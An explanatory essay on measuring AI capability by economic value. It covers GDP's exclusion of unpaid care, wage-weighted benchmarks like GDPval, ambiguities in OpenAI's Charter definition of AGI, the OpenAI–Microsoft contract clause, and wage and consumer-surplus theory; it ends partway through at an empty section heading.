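# Economic-value measures of AI capability and what they leave out

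## What it means to measure AI by economic value

Economic-value measures of AI capability describe what an AI system can do by what people pay for the same work. Economic value means what buyers pay for a good or service, or what an employer pays for the labour that produces it. AI developers use economic value to define the systems they hope to build and to choose tasks for testing them. Developers and their customers also use it to estimate how much the time saved by AI is worth in money.

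Measuring AI by economic value follows the conventions of economic statistics, which generally leave out unpaid care at home. National statisticians count an hour of childcare in gross domestic product (GDP) if the parents pay a nursery, or a nanny who works in their home, but not if the child's father provides the same care himself.

### GDP and the production boundary

GDP is the total value added by all the producers in a country over a period (plus some taxes on products, minus subsidies). Value added is the value of a producer's output minus the value of the goods and services used to make it. Suppose a nursery takes in $1,000 in a week and spends $200 on food, nappies and electricity. It has added $800 of value, out of which it pays its staff.

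GDP follows the rules of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for economic statistics. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, drafted for the 2025 edition, explains the production boundary, the line between activity that counts in GDP and activity that does not. Statisticians count what governments and charities provide free, such as an hour at a state nursery. They also count goods that households make for themselves, such as the vegetables that a farming family eats, and the housing that owner-occupiers in effect provide to themselves. They leave out services that members of a household produce for one another, such as cooking, cleaning, repairs and childcare, but they do count the work of paid domestic staff, such as a nanny.

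The IMF's *Measuring GDP* gives the example of a baker whose loaf adds to GDP when he bakes it for a customer but not when he bakes it for his family. The example is awkward because the System of National Accounts includes foodstuffs that a household produces for itself but not the preparation of its meals, and a home-baked loaf could be classified as either.

The United Nations accepts that caring for one's own child is productive in an economic sense, but excludes it from the national accounts because of what the accounts are for. A father who looks after his own child has already decided that his household will consume the service, so the income he notionally earns can't be spent on anything else and has little bearing on inflation or markets. Including large sums of this kind would obscure the flows that policymakers watch. It would also make unemployment "virtually impossible by definition",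 because everyone who did housework for their own family would count as self-employed. The IMF gives a more practical reason for the exclusion, which is that unpaid work is hard to measure and value accurately. Better surveys could meet the IMF's objection but not the United Nations' objection, which doesn't depend on how accurately the work is measured.

The drafters describe the boundary as a deliberate compromise and concede that leaving out unpaid household work is a significant limitation when people use GDP to judge economic well-being. They encourage countries to publish separate, extended accounts. According to the United Nations, the published 2025 edition keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has kept an extended account for nearly thirty years. BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production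 Statistics* reports that household production was 16 percent of the extended GDP in 2024.

Unpaid work here means activity that people do without pay but could hire someone else to do. Payne's *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services* gives the usual test, which is whether a third person hired on the market could do the activity without changing its usefulness to the household. Cooking meets this test, but sleeping does not. Feeding and supervising a child meet it too, though childcare meets it less clearly when the child wants a particular parent. *Including unpaid household activities*, an OECD working paper, lists volunteering among the things that GDP excludes. GDP also excludes much civic work, meaning the unpaid activity that sustains public life, such as local meetings and community organising.

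People who judge how well a country's people live by its GDP are using GDP as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. This practice is widespread, although the United Nations drafters note that compilers of national accounts routinely advise against it.

### Occupations, tasks and wages

GDP is a total for a whole country, but AI researchers usually want to know about particular pieces of work, so they use labour-market measures. An occupation is a kind of job, such as nurse or accountant, and a task is one of the things people do in that job. A wage is the price of a worker's time. An occupation's wage bill is the number of workers in it multiplied by their average pay.

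Researchers use the wage bill to decide which occupations matter most. An occupation with 200,000 workers earning $30,000 a year and one with 20,000 workers earning $300,000 a year each have a wage bill of $6 billion, so they rank equally, although ten times as many people do the lower-paid job.

Researchers take the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, which describes each occupation as a list of rated tasks. It contains more than 19,000 task statements, linked to over 2,000 detailed work activities and, at the top of the hierarchy, 41 general ones, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. The US Department of Labor says the data come from continuing surveys of workers in each occupation, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts. The ratings cover each task's importance, relevance and frequency. As of the August 2026 release, 912 occupations had data from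 workers or experts, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* page.

The people surveyed all answer as holders or observers of a job. Nobody asks a father about the tasks involved in parenting, and the database includes what he does at home only if other people are paid to do the same work.

### Definitions, priced benchmarks and hours saved

People use economic value to measure AI in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in benchmarks, and in counts of hours saved.

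Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several rival definitions. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, in which AGI is less prominent. The older definition still matters because it makes the labour market part of the test for general intelligence.

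A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In a priced benchmark, the tasks are chosen, weighted or labelled by wages or actual payments. Two examples from OpenAI are GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software projects with their real payouts.

Hours saved are the time a task takes without AI minus the time it takes with AI, including checking and correction. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI reported that its best models completed GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but noted that this figure counts only the time the model runs and leaves out the human oversight and rework that a real workplace needs. The average GDPval task takes an expert seven hours, so at that rate the model needs about four minutes. If the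 expert then spends two hours checking and correcting the result, the saving is a little under five hours, and the task is completed between three and four times faster.

Behind all three lies the same piece of arithmetic:

$$\text{value} = \text{hours} \times \text{hourly wage}$$

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) prices each task by multiplying the average estimate of how long it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation, so a seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. Converting hours saved into money takes the same multiplication. The OpenAI Charter contains no formula, but checking whether a system outperforms humans at "most" valuable work would require adding up the work somehow. The obvious measure is the wage bill, which is all of an occupation's paid hours times its average hourly pay. Benchmarks built on real payouts instead use the price that a client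 agreed to.

With a list of tasks $T$, hours $h_i$ and wage $w_i$ for each task $i$, and a mark $s_i$ that is 1 if the AI system succeeds and 0 if it fails, the share of economic value that the system can handle is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} s_i\, h_i\, w_i}{\sum_{i \in T} h_i\, w_i}$$

Few published scores follow this formula exactly. GDPval reports its headline result as a plain percentage of work products and uses wages at an earlier stage, to choose the occupations. The formula is still useful for identifying the judgements someone has to make, one each in $T$, $w$ and $s$.

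OpenAI's GDPval draws its task list, $T$, only from occupations in which at least 60 percent of the tasks, weighted by their O\*NET ratings, are digital. It excludes physical work, tasks that need communication between people, and tasks that rest on extensive tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully state. Nearly all of a nursery worker's day consists of such tasks. She lifts and feeds children, which requires her to be physically present, and she comforts them, which goes better if they know her.

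The wage $w$ is partly a matter of choice. Patwardhan and colleagues use the median for the occupation in the United States. The mean would be higher in occupations where a few people earn a great deal, and using another country's wages would change every figure. The range is even wider for the father at home. A statistician can value his hour at what a childcare worker earns or at what he gives up by not being at his own job, which may be several times as much if he is a lawyer.

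A measure must also define success. In GDPval, professionals from the occupation compare the AI system's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and rate it as better, as good or worse. The score depends on whether "as good" counts as success. An employer might apply a stricter standard, such as whether she could send the document to a client without reading it. An hour spent looking after a two-year-old produces no document to compare, and the results may take years to show.

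The same arithmetic works for unpaid work. In *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, Bridgman (2026) also values household labour by multiplying hours by a wage. The formula could therefore price the father's hour. Measures of AI omit that hour because nobody listed it among the things to value before the calculation began.

### From exams to work

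Earlier benchmarks resembled schoolwork. The standard example is MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects, with no wages attached. OpenAI says it moved on because academic tests and coding contests helped push AI models to reason better but fell short of what many people do in their everyday work. The company describes a progression from MMLU to SWE-Bench, in which models fix software bugs, and to tests of machine-learning engineering and of reasoning about research papers. SWE-Lancer and then GDPval followed.

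Patwardhan and colleagues add that testing AI systems on real work could give notice of economic effects before they appear in the statistics. Economists can study how many firms adopt AI, or how much GDP growth it brings, but those figures arrive late. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

These are good reasons, and they also suit a company that sells AI to employers. OpenAI ends its announcement of GDPval by inviting customers to contribute to the next round. Exam scores are a proxy for usefulness, and a test made from real work products is closer to what buyers want to know. But it is still a proxy, and it is open to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's principle that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. OpenAI has already trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and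 it did. The model may have become better at office work, but a higher score on the test it was trained to improve on can't settle whether it did.

### What economic measures offer

The strongest argument for economic measures is that they provide a common unit. A legal brief, a repaired program and a set of accounts are very different, but each took somebody time and cost somebody money, so a researcher can add them together in hours or dollars. A researcher couldn't do that with any number of MMLU questions. National accountants also rely on a common unit, using the prices that buyers and sellers agree on to value everything else in the accounts, directly or indirectly.

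A wage or a payment is also evidence of demand. A client who offers money for a freelance job wants the result enough to pay for it, so an AI system that can do the job is of some use to at least one person, whereas an exam question is only evidence that an examiner thought it worth asking. Payment is weak evidence of how much the work matters, but it is much better than a researcher's guess about what might be useful.

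For jobs policy, no older test is an obvious rival to economic measures. Official statistics on employment and pay are organised by occupation, as are the task lists in O\*NET. If an AI system does well on a bookkeeper's tasks, a labour ministry can look up how many bookkeepers there are and what they earn. A high mark in an exam on accounting principles would be much less useful to the ministry. But OpenAI itself cautions that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. If that is right, a ministry that uses a score on the listed tasks to forecast how many bookkeepers employers will want is likely to get the number wrong.

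## Conceptual analysis: AGI defined by economically valuable work

OpenAI's April 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described building such systems as OpenAI's new mission, but the mission in the Charter is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

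One of the Charter's promises depends on the phrase "most economically valuable work". If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. To keep that promise, someone at OpenAI would have to decide what the phrase means and judge how close the other project was to building a system that fits it.

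OpenAI has also used a definition that doesn't mention work. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet this definition but not the one based on economically valuable work if it were too slow or too expensive for anyone to employ.

### Four ways to count "most"

The Charter doesn't specify a unit for "most", and the choice of unit can decide whether a system qualifies as AGI. For example, in an invented town of 100 workers, 60 do care work for 25 hours a week each at $16 an hour, and 40 do office work for 40 hours a week each at $50 an hour. A database lists 22 tasks for the care jobs and 18 for the office jobs. An AI system outperforms the office workers at everything they do but can't do any care work.

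| Unit | Office work | Care work | Share the AI system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tasks | 18 | 22 | 45% |
| Workers | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Weekly hours | 1,600 | 1,500 | 52% |
| Weekly wage bill | $80,000 | $24,000 | 77% |

The system does most of the town's work when work is measured by hours or by wage bill, but not when it is measured by tasks or by workers. The task count is the least stable of the four measures because it depends on how finely the database's compilers divide each job. The wage bill gives an hour of care less than a third of the weight of an hour in an office. It is the obvious choice of measure, but economists have several reasons to doubt that wages track worth so closely.

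Suppose the townspeople also spend 2,000 hours a week cooking and looking after their own children. If those hours count as work, the system's share of hours falls from 52 to 31 percent, but the wage bill does not change.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a survey of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, describes two economic definitions that use different units. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Charter, by contrast, requires better work than a human's. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Their test doesn't require a list of work, and a currency trader could pass it by luck.

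"Outperform" is vague too. The Charter doesn't say whether a system must outperform a typical worker or the best in the field, and it doesn't mention cost, which can vary widely for the same system. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI's o3, an older model, needed about $30 of computing for each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI when it ran efficiently, and as much as $3,000 when it did not. An employer would want to know which figure applied before deciding whether the system outperformed a human worker.

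### Prices before and after the economy adjusts

More than half of England's people once worked in agriculture, and machines such as tractors now do most of what they did. Nobody considers these machines generally intelligent, so doing a large share of people's work is not enough to make a machine AGI.

Suppose 60 of every 100 workers are farmers and all 100 earn the same wage. Tractors and harvesters then make food cheap, and 58 of the farmers move to other jobs. At the old wages, the machines have taken over 58 percent of all work by value, but at the new wages their contribution looks small, because farm labour is only 2 percent of the wage bill. If "valuable" means valuable at the old prices, a tractor would fall short of being AGI only because it needs a driver, and a fleet of driverless farm machines would satisfy the Charter's wording.

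The computer scientist Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects to the definition on historical grounds. When a machine can do a kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people mostly stop doing it. They find new work, much of which nobody could have predicted. A farmer a thousand years ago couldn't have imagined a rheumatologist or a financial controller. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would beat people at whatever work they take up in response to it. If he is right, no system can meet the definition for long, because its success changes which work is valuable.

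The usual reply is to apply the test after the economy has adjusted. A system would then count as AGI only if it could still do most of the valuable work once prices had fallen and people had moved to new jobs. Tractors fail this test, as they should, because they can't do the jobs that farm workers' descendants took up. A sufficiently general system might be able to do the new jobs too, and so pass.

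The reply shows that the definition is coherent, though much more demanding than it looks. Togelius's history can't settle whether anything could meet it, because every earlier machine was narrow and left other work for people to move into. The disagreement is about whether people will keep finding paid work that the new system can't do.

Measuring economic value after the economy has adjusted to a system can understate the system's effect. Someone in 1800 who learned how small a share of a modern economy farm machinery makes up might conclude that it would never matter. Similarly, if office work became almost free while people still paid for manual work, an AI system that had transformed every office in the world would account for little of the remaining wage bill and would fail the test. Today's prices better show how much present work a system would change. But fifty years of ordinary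 software could also meet a definition based on them, with each program taking over a little more work and no moment at which anyone would say that AGI had arrived.

Togelius also imagines taking a large language model back to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery. It couldn't milk cows or bring in the harvest, and the economy of the time could support only a few professional advisers. His point also applies to places, since a system could do most of the paid work in London but very little in a region where most people still farm.

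### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what happens once the economy has adjusted to AGI, which it defines as making it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or "compute". This definition is stricter than the Charter's in requiring "all" such work rather than "most", but looser in that the machine need not be better or cheaper than a person, only able to do the work if given enough compute. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI developer Anthropic since May 2025.

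In the model, the amount done of any kind of work $\omega$ at time $t$ is

$$X_t(\omega) = L_t(\omega) + \frac{Q_t(\omega)}{\alpha_t(\omega)}$$

Here $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the compute assigned to the work, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If $\alpha$ is infinite, no machine can do the work. Restrepo assumes that $\alpha$ eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

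Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output can't keep rising forever unless the amount or price of this work does too. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without its price soaring. He suggests that this category may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and academic economics. He calls both lists illustrative because the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

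Compute eventually comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside the machines. Restrepo explains why people and machines don't each specialise in what they do relatively best, as David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage might suggest. If only people did some essential task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything done by machines expanded, and growth would stall. The economy does better by moving compute into that task as well. Supplementary work doesn't limit growth, so some of it can stay with people.

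Wages then depend on how much compute a worker saves. Suppose replacing an accountant for an hour takes 10 units of compute, and each unit would add $4 to output if used elsewhere. The accountant then earns $40 an hour. Even if the economy grows a hundredfold as people build more computers, she will still earn $40. In supplementary jobs that machines could do but don't, workers earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate the jobs.

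When all work has been automated in this way, labour's share of GDP is the compute needed to replace people's work, divided by the sum of that compute and the compute the economy actually has. Suppose replacing people's work would take 100 units. If the economy has 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. At 900 units they receive a tenth, and at 9,900 units a hundredth, although their pay has not fallen. Restrepo shows that the share tends to zero as compute grows.

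Restrepo argues that workers still earn at least as much in total as before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before, so a competitive economy can't pay them less. He concedes that the argument fails if land or some other resource is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete for it, though he expects AGI to ease such shortages. Individual workers can still lose pay. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is a missing algorithm, firms automate a task as soon as the algorithm appears, and the pay of people who have no other task left falls suddenly. If compute is scarce, the change is gradual.

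According to Restrepo, much of today's work might never be automated in this economy, because compute would go to things like fusion energy and defence against asteroids. People could still do the work in hospitality and live performance. "Most" is therefore as ambiguous here as in the invented town, because most people might still be doing their current jobs while nearly all income came from machines.

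The assumption that matters most for care is that all work can be replaced. Restrepo considers the objection that therapists and nurses offer a human touch. He answers that enough compute could make up for any deficit, and asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked that touch. His answer is persuasive for diagnosis but weaker where the person is part of what the client wants, as when a widow wants company from someone who knew her husband. No amount of compute can supply that, so $\alpha$ would be infinite. By Restrepo's definitions, if such work were also a bottleneck, its price would have to rise without limit for the economy to keep growing, and the people who did it would become very well paid.

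He ends by saying that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed", meaning that output would hardly change. The father from the previous section would still be missed by his child, though his work at home with the child counts in neither the labour income nor the GDP used to calculate labour's share.

### The definition in a contract

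For several years, a good deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, signed a 36-page agreement in 2019 that became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the agreement defines AGI in the words of OpenAI's Charter, changed only to the singular.

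Press reports describe a later test that includes a sum of money. Two accounts, both based on reporting by the technology news site The Information, differ slightly on its terms. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* says that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat an OpenAI model as AGI once it generated at least $100 billion in profit, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says that the agreement kept a version of the Charter's work test, referring to "commercially valuable work", and added that the systems must generate maximum returns of about $100 billion or more for early investors.

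Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, later shown in court, set a similar figure, $92 billion, as the target return on its investment. This was an investor's goal and not a test for AGI, but it suggests that Microsoft was considering returns on that scale at the time.

Profit is a poor guide to how much work a system can do. A company might earn $100 billion from one very popular narrow product. Another might build a system that could do every job in the economy, but have to sell it at close to cost because rivals had equally good systems. That system would easily pass the Charter's test but fail the profit test. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was making a loss and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could have taken years to reach the threshold whatever its models could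 do.

The companies appear to have dropped the condition in 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) traced the clause through their public statements. On 27 February, the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

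The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, takes its phrase about technology progress to mean that the "until AGI" condition no longer applies. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, calls the phrase only an apparent reference to the AGI clause. Both readings are plausible, since the phrase has no other obvious purpose.

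OpenAI says the new terms give both companies greater predictability. OpenAI also gained the right to sell through any cloud provider, so the vagueness of "AGI" may not have been the main reason for the change. Still, ending the payments in 2030 avoids the dispute over the word "most" that could arise if they ended when machines outperformed humans at "most economically valuable work".

### The "AGI era"

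OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, just over four months after the new agreement. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

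OpenAI has not gone as far as its president. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not formally claim AGI. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, chief executive Sam Altman reportedly complained days before the launch that nobody had defined AGI well and that the label was at best marketing with no real relevance. He had been saying similar things for a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that in August 2025 he thought the term not very useful, and contrasts this with the deals worth billions that depended on the term at the time. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since preferred a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and have said they will define what that means when they reach it.

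Business Standard compares Astra with the Charter's definition and finds the clearest progress in autonomy. Given a goal, the model can fill in forms, work in a spreadsheet, or install and troubleshoot software largely on its own. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Converting these scores into a share of all paid work would require a further argument about how well the chosen tasks represent that work.

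Brockman's claim also seems limited to computer work. Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*, a Turkish report, quotes him as saying that Astra can do anything a person can do with a computer. Even if that is true, Astra would be like the AI system in the invented town, which did most of the work when measured by hours and wages, but not when measured by workers or tasks.

### How physical work dropped out

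Economically valuable work, in the Charter's sense, includes physical work such as plumbing and nursery work, because people are paid to do it. Most discussion of AGI nevertheless assumes the relevant work is done at a screen.

Earlier ideas of general machine intelligence included physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives both examples and includes an explanation by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, of why definitions changed. Computers turned out to be good at many things people find difficult, such as advanced mathematics, and bad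 at things people find easy, such as folding laundry. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

Science News reports that the definition then narrowed again, to most of the "economically valuable" tasks that a person could do at a computer. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark favors digital occupations, so it fits this narrower definition better than the Charter's.

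Researchers may reasonably test what current systems can attempt, but the difficulty of building robots is no reason to think that physical work matters less. A definition that excludes work because machines are bad at it also makes AGI easier to reach. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related complaint about a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind, which grades AI systems on non-physical tasks. They find the exclusion "particularly mysterious" because physical tasks seem no harder to turn into a test. For example, an observer can easily check whether a machine has made a pot of coffee.

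### Unexamined values and observable results

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that no definition of AGI can be neutral. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, so deciding which abilities count as intelligence partly involves deciding which are worth having. They follow Morris and her co-authors in objecting that OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work assumes other types of work are less valuable. Iyer (2024), in *What Do We Mean When We Say "Artificial General Intelligence?"*, brought this objection to a wider audience on Tech Policy Press and added that people rarely scrutinize the values behind executives' definitions.

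The charge that this definition devalues unpaid work is too strong if the definition is only a label. Someone can count only paid work without thinking unpaid work is worth less. National accountants, for example, leave out most unpaid services but still call them productive. OpenAI's Charter also separates what AGI is from whom it should benefit, so a parent at home might gain a great deal from AGI even though the definition counts only paid work.

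But the Charter also uses the definition to describe what the company will try to build. Used this way, a system that helps a father with a difficult toddler doesn't count unless it also does something people are paid for. The critics have a better case here. They cite research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens showing that when institutions adopt a common measure, such as university rankings, people organise labour and resources around it and gradually take it for granted. Less powerful groups sometimes respond by insisting that certain things can't be measured at all.

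Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a definition can contain values, but they want people to state their choices openly and let those affected help make them. OpenAI does fairly well on openness, and they describe its definition as perhaps the most explicit about its values. It does worse on participation, since the company wrote the definition itself.

The main defence of economic definitions is that people can check whether a system meets them without first settling what a mind is. Nilsson offered his employment test as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. An observer can see whether a machine gets the payroll right without knowing whether it understands money or is conscious. Morris makes the same case for her scheme, which is based on what a system can do, not how it does it. Scientific American quotes her as calling it "a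 very practical, empirical definition".

This is a good reason to define AGI by results, but it doesn't show that the results should be economic. Morris and her colleagues reject definitions based on economic value alone, and want tasks that reflect other things people value, even if these are harder to measure. Their scheme could give a system credit for talking with a lonely neighbour, but not for helping him out of bed, because that is a physical task. However, it doesn't specify the tasks or how many of them make a system general.

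An economic definition has an advantage here because employers and customers have already produced a list of work with prices. The Charter's version is still hard to check, since OpenAI never specified a unit for "most" or a date for the prices. The reported $100 billion test would have been far easier to check, as an auditor could have applied it from the accounts, but it would have revealed almost nothing about which jobs the system could do. A neighbour can see whether a father is looking after his child, but a test based on market records would miss this unpaid care, however carefully OpenAI defined "most".

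## Economic theory: what a wage or price fails to show

The wage bill uses wages as weights, which economists can defend by pointing to how a competitive market sets wages. They can also name several conditions under which this defence fails, most of which apply to care work.

### How a competitive market sets a wage

Suppose a cleaning firm has room for a few more staff. The first cleaner it hires brings in $40 an hour, the second $30, the third $20, and the fourth, who gets only the odd jobs that remain, $12. If cleaners cost $20 an hour, the firm hires three, because the fourth would cost more than she brings in. Economists call the output that one more hour of work adds its marginal product. A firm that wants to make as much profit as it can goes on hiring until

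$$w = p \times MP$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $p$ is the price of the firm's output and $MP$ is the marginal product.

Competition stops the wage from falling below this level. If the firm paid $14 for work that brings in $20, a rival could offer $16 and still make money, and the bidding would continue until the wage was close to $20. Clients pay $p$ only if the cleaning is worth at least that much to them. In such a market, a wage of $20 is good evidence that one more hour of cleaning is worth about $20 to somebody.

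This reasoning assumes that clients can judge what they are buying, pay for it with their own money and receive all the benefit. It also assumes that employers can see what each worker adds and have to compete for workers. Office cleaning comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but nursery care doesn't. Two-year-olds can't judge the care they receive, other people pay for it, and nobody can say exactly what each member of staff has contributed to each child's development.

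### Water, diamonds and the last hour

Even in a perfectly competitive market, a wage shows only what the last hour of labor hired is worth to the employer. Suppose a firm hires three cleaners, and the first brings in $40 an hour, the second $30 and the third $20. Each earns $20 an hour, so together they cost the firm $60 an hour and bring in $90.

Adam Smith posed a puzzle about prices in 1776. People can't live without water, yet it costs almost nothing, while diamonds have little practical use and cost a great deal. Economists later solved it by separating marginal value from total value. A person would give nearly anything for her first litre of water each day, because it keeps her alive, but she uses the two-hundredth on the lawn. Because water is plentiful, she can buy every litre, including the first, for what the two-hundredth is worth to her. Diamonds are so scarce that even the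 last one sold goes to somebody who wants it badly.

A price is the right guide to a small change, such as supplying one more litre of water, but it greatly understates what the whole water supply is worth. Ranking occupations by wage bill, as OpenAI did in choosing jobs for GDPval, values every hour of work in an occupation at the price of the last hour. If many people are able and willing to wash and feed hospital patients, the wage for this work will be low, however badly the patients would fare if nobody did it.

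### Consumer surplus and free AI tools

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and what she pays. If a woman would pay $5 for a litre of water and gets it for a cent, her surplus is $4.99. When a chatbot is free, the user's whole benefit is surplus, and GDP includes very little of it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus for adults in the United States. They surveyed about 1,500 users of AI tools in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. Each person considered one offer to give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists asked what people would accept to lose the tools, not what they would pay to get them, because they already had access.

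From the answers they estimated the probability that a user accepts an offer of $p$ dollars:

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)$$

$\Lambda$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen to fit the answers. The average valuation is the area under the curve of refusals:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \left[1 - \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)\right] dp$$

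A user who would accept no less than $30 adds 30 to this area before averaging, and one who would refuse every offer adds 500. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025. The economists compare this with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's page tracking the estimates, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

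Collis and Brynjolfsson gave an earlier estimate, $97 billion for 2024, in a Wall Street Journal article that Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) excerpts. Slides by Collis show the calculation, which multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. The 2025 estimate also uses $98 a month, so it is higher, at $116 billion, only because it counts more users.

The totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up the tools for about $11. If everyone had valued them at that median, the total would have been about $16 billion. Another 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation caps their valuations at that amount, so the estimate is too low if they meant what they said. But the offers were hypothetical, and some of the people who refused would probably accept a real $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues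 acknowledge both problems. Their totals also leave out effects on other people and longer-term effects such as addiction or the loss of expertise.

Consumer surplus has a great advantage as a measure of AI because it includes uses with no wage attached. About half of the people in the 2026 survey didn't use AI for work. If a father asks a chatbot about his daughter's rash, his benefit counts in the $172 billion. But the estimate is for access to the tools as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the value came from advice about rashes and how much from help with spreadsheets.

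### Whose money counts

A price depends on how much buyers want something and on how much money they have. Suppose a retired banker would pay $80 an hour for help with dressing, though he could dress slowly on his own. A widow who can't dress without help can offer only $12. A carer who takes the best-paid work will go to the banker, and the market value of her hour will be higher there, although the widow needs it more.

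*Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001) points out that people tend to need care most when they are least able to pay for it. Infants are the extreme case, because they have nothing to sell and no court would enforce a loan against their future earnings. Someone else has to pay, usually the family or the state, so the carer's wage depends on how rich and how generous that payer is.

A survey that asks how much money people would accept to give up a product avoids part of this problem, since a poor respondent can ask for $500 without having $500. But $50 still means more to her than to a rich respondent, so she may accept less to give up her chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found that income was only weakly related to valuations of AI tools.

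### Benefits to people who don't pay

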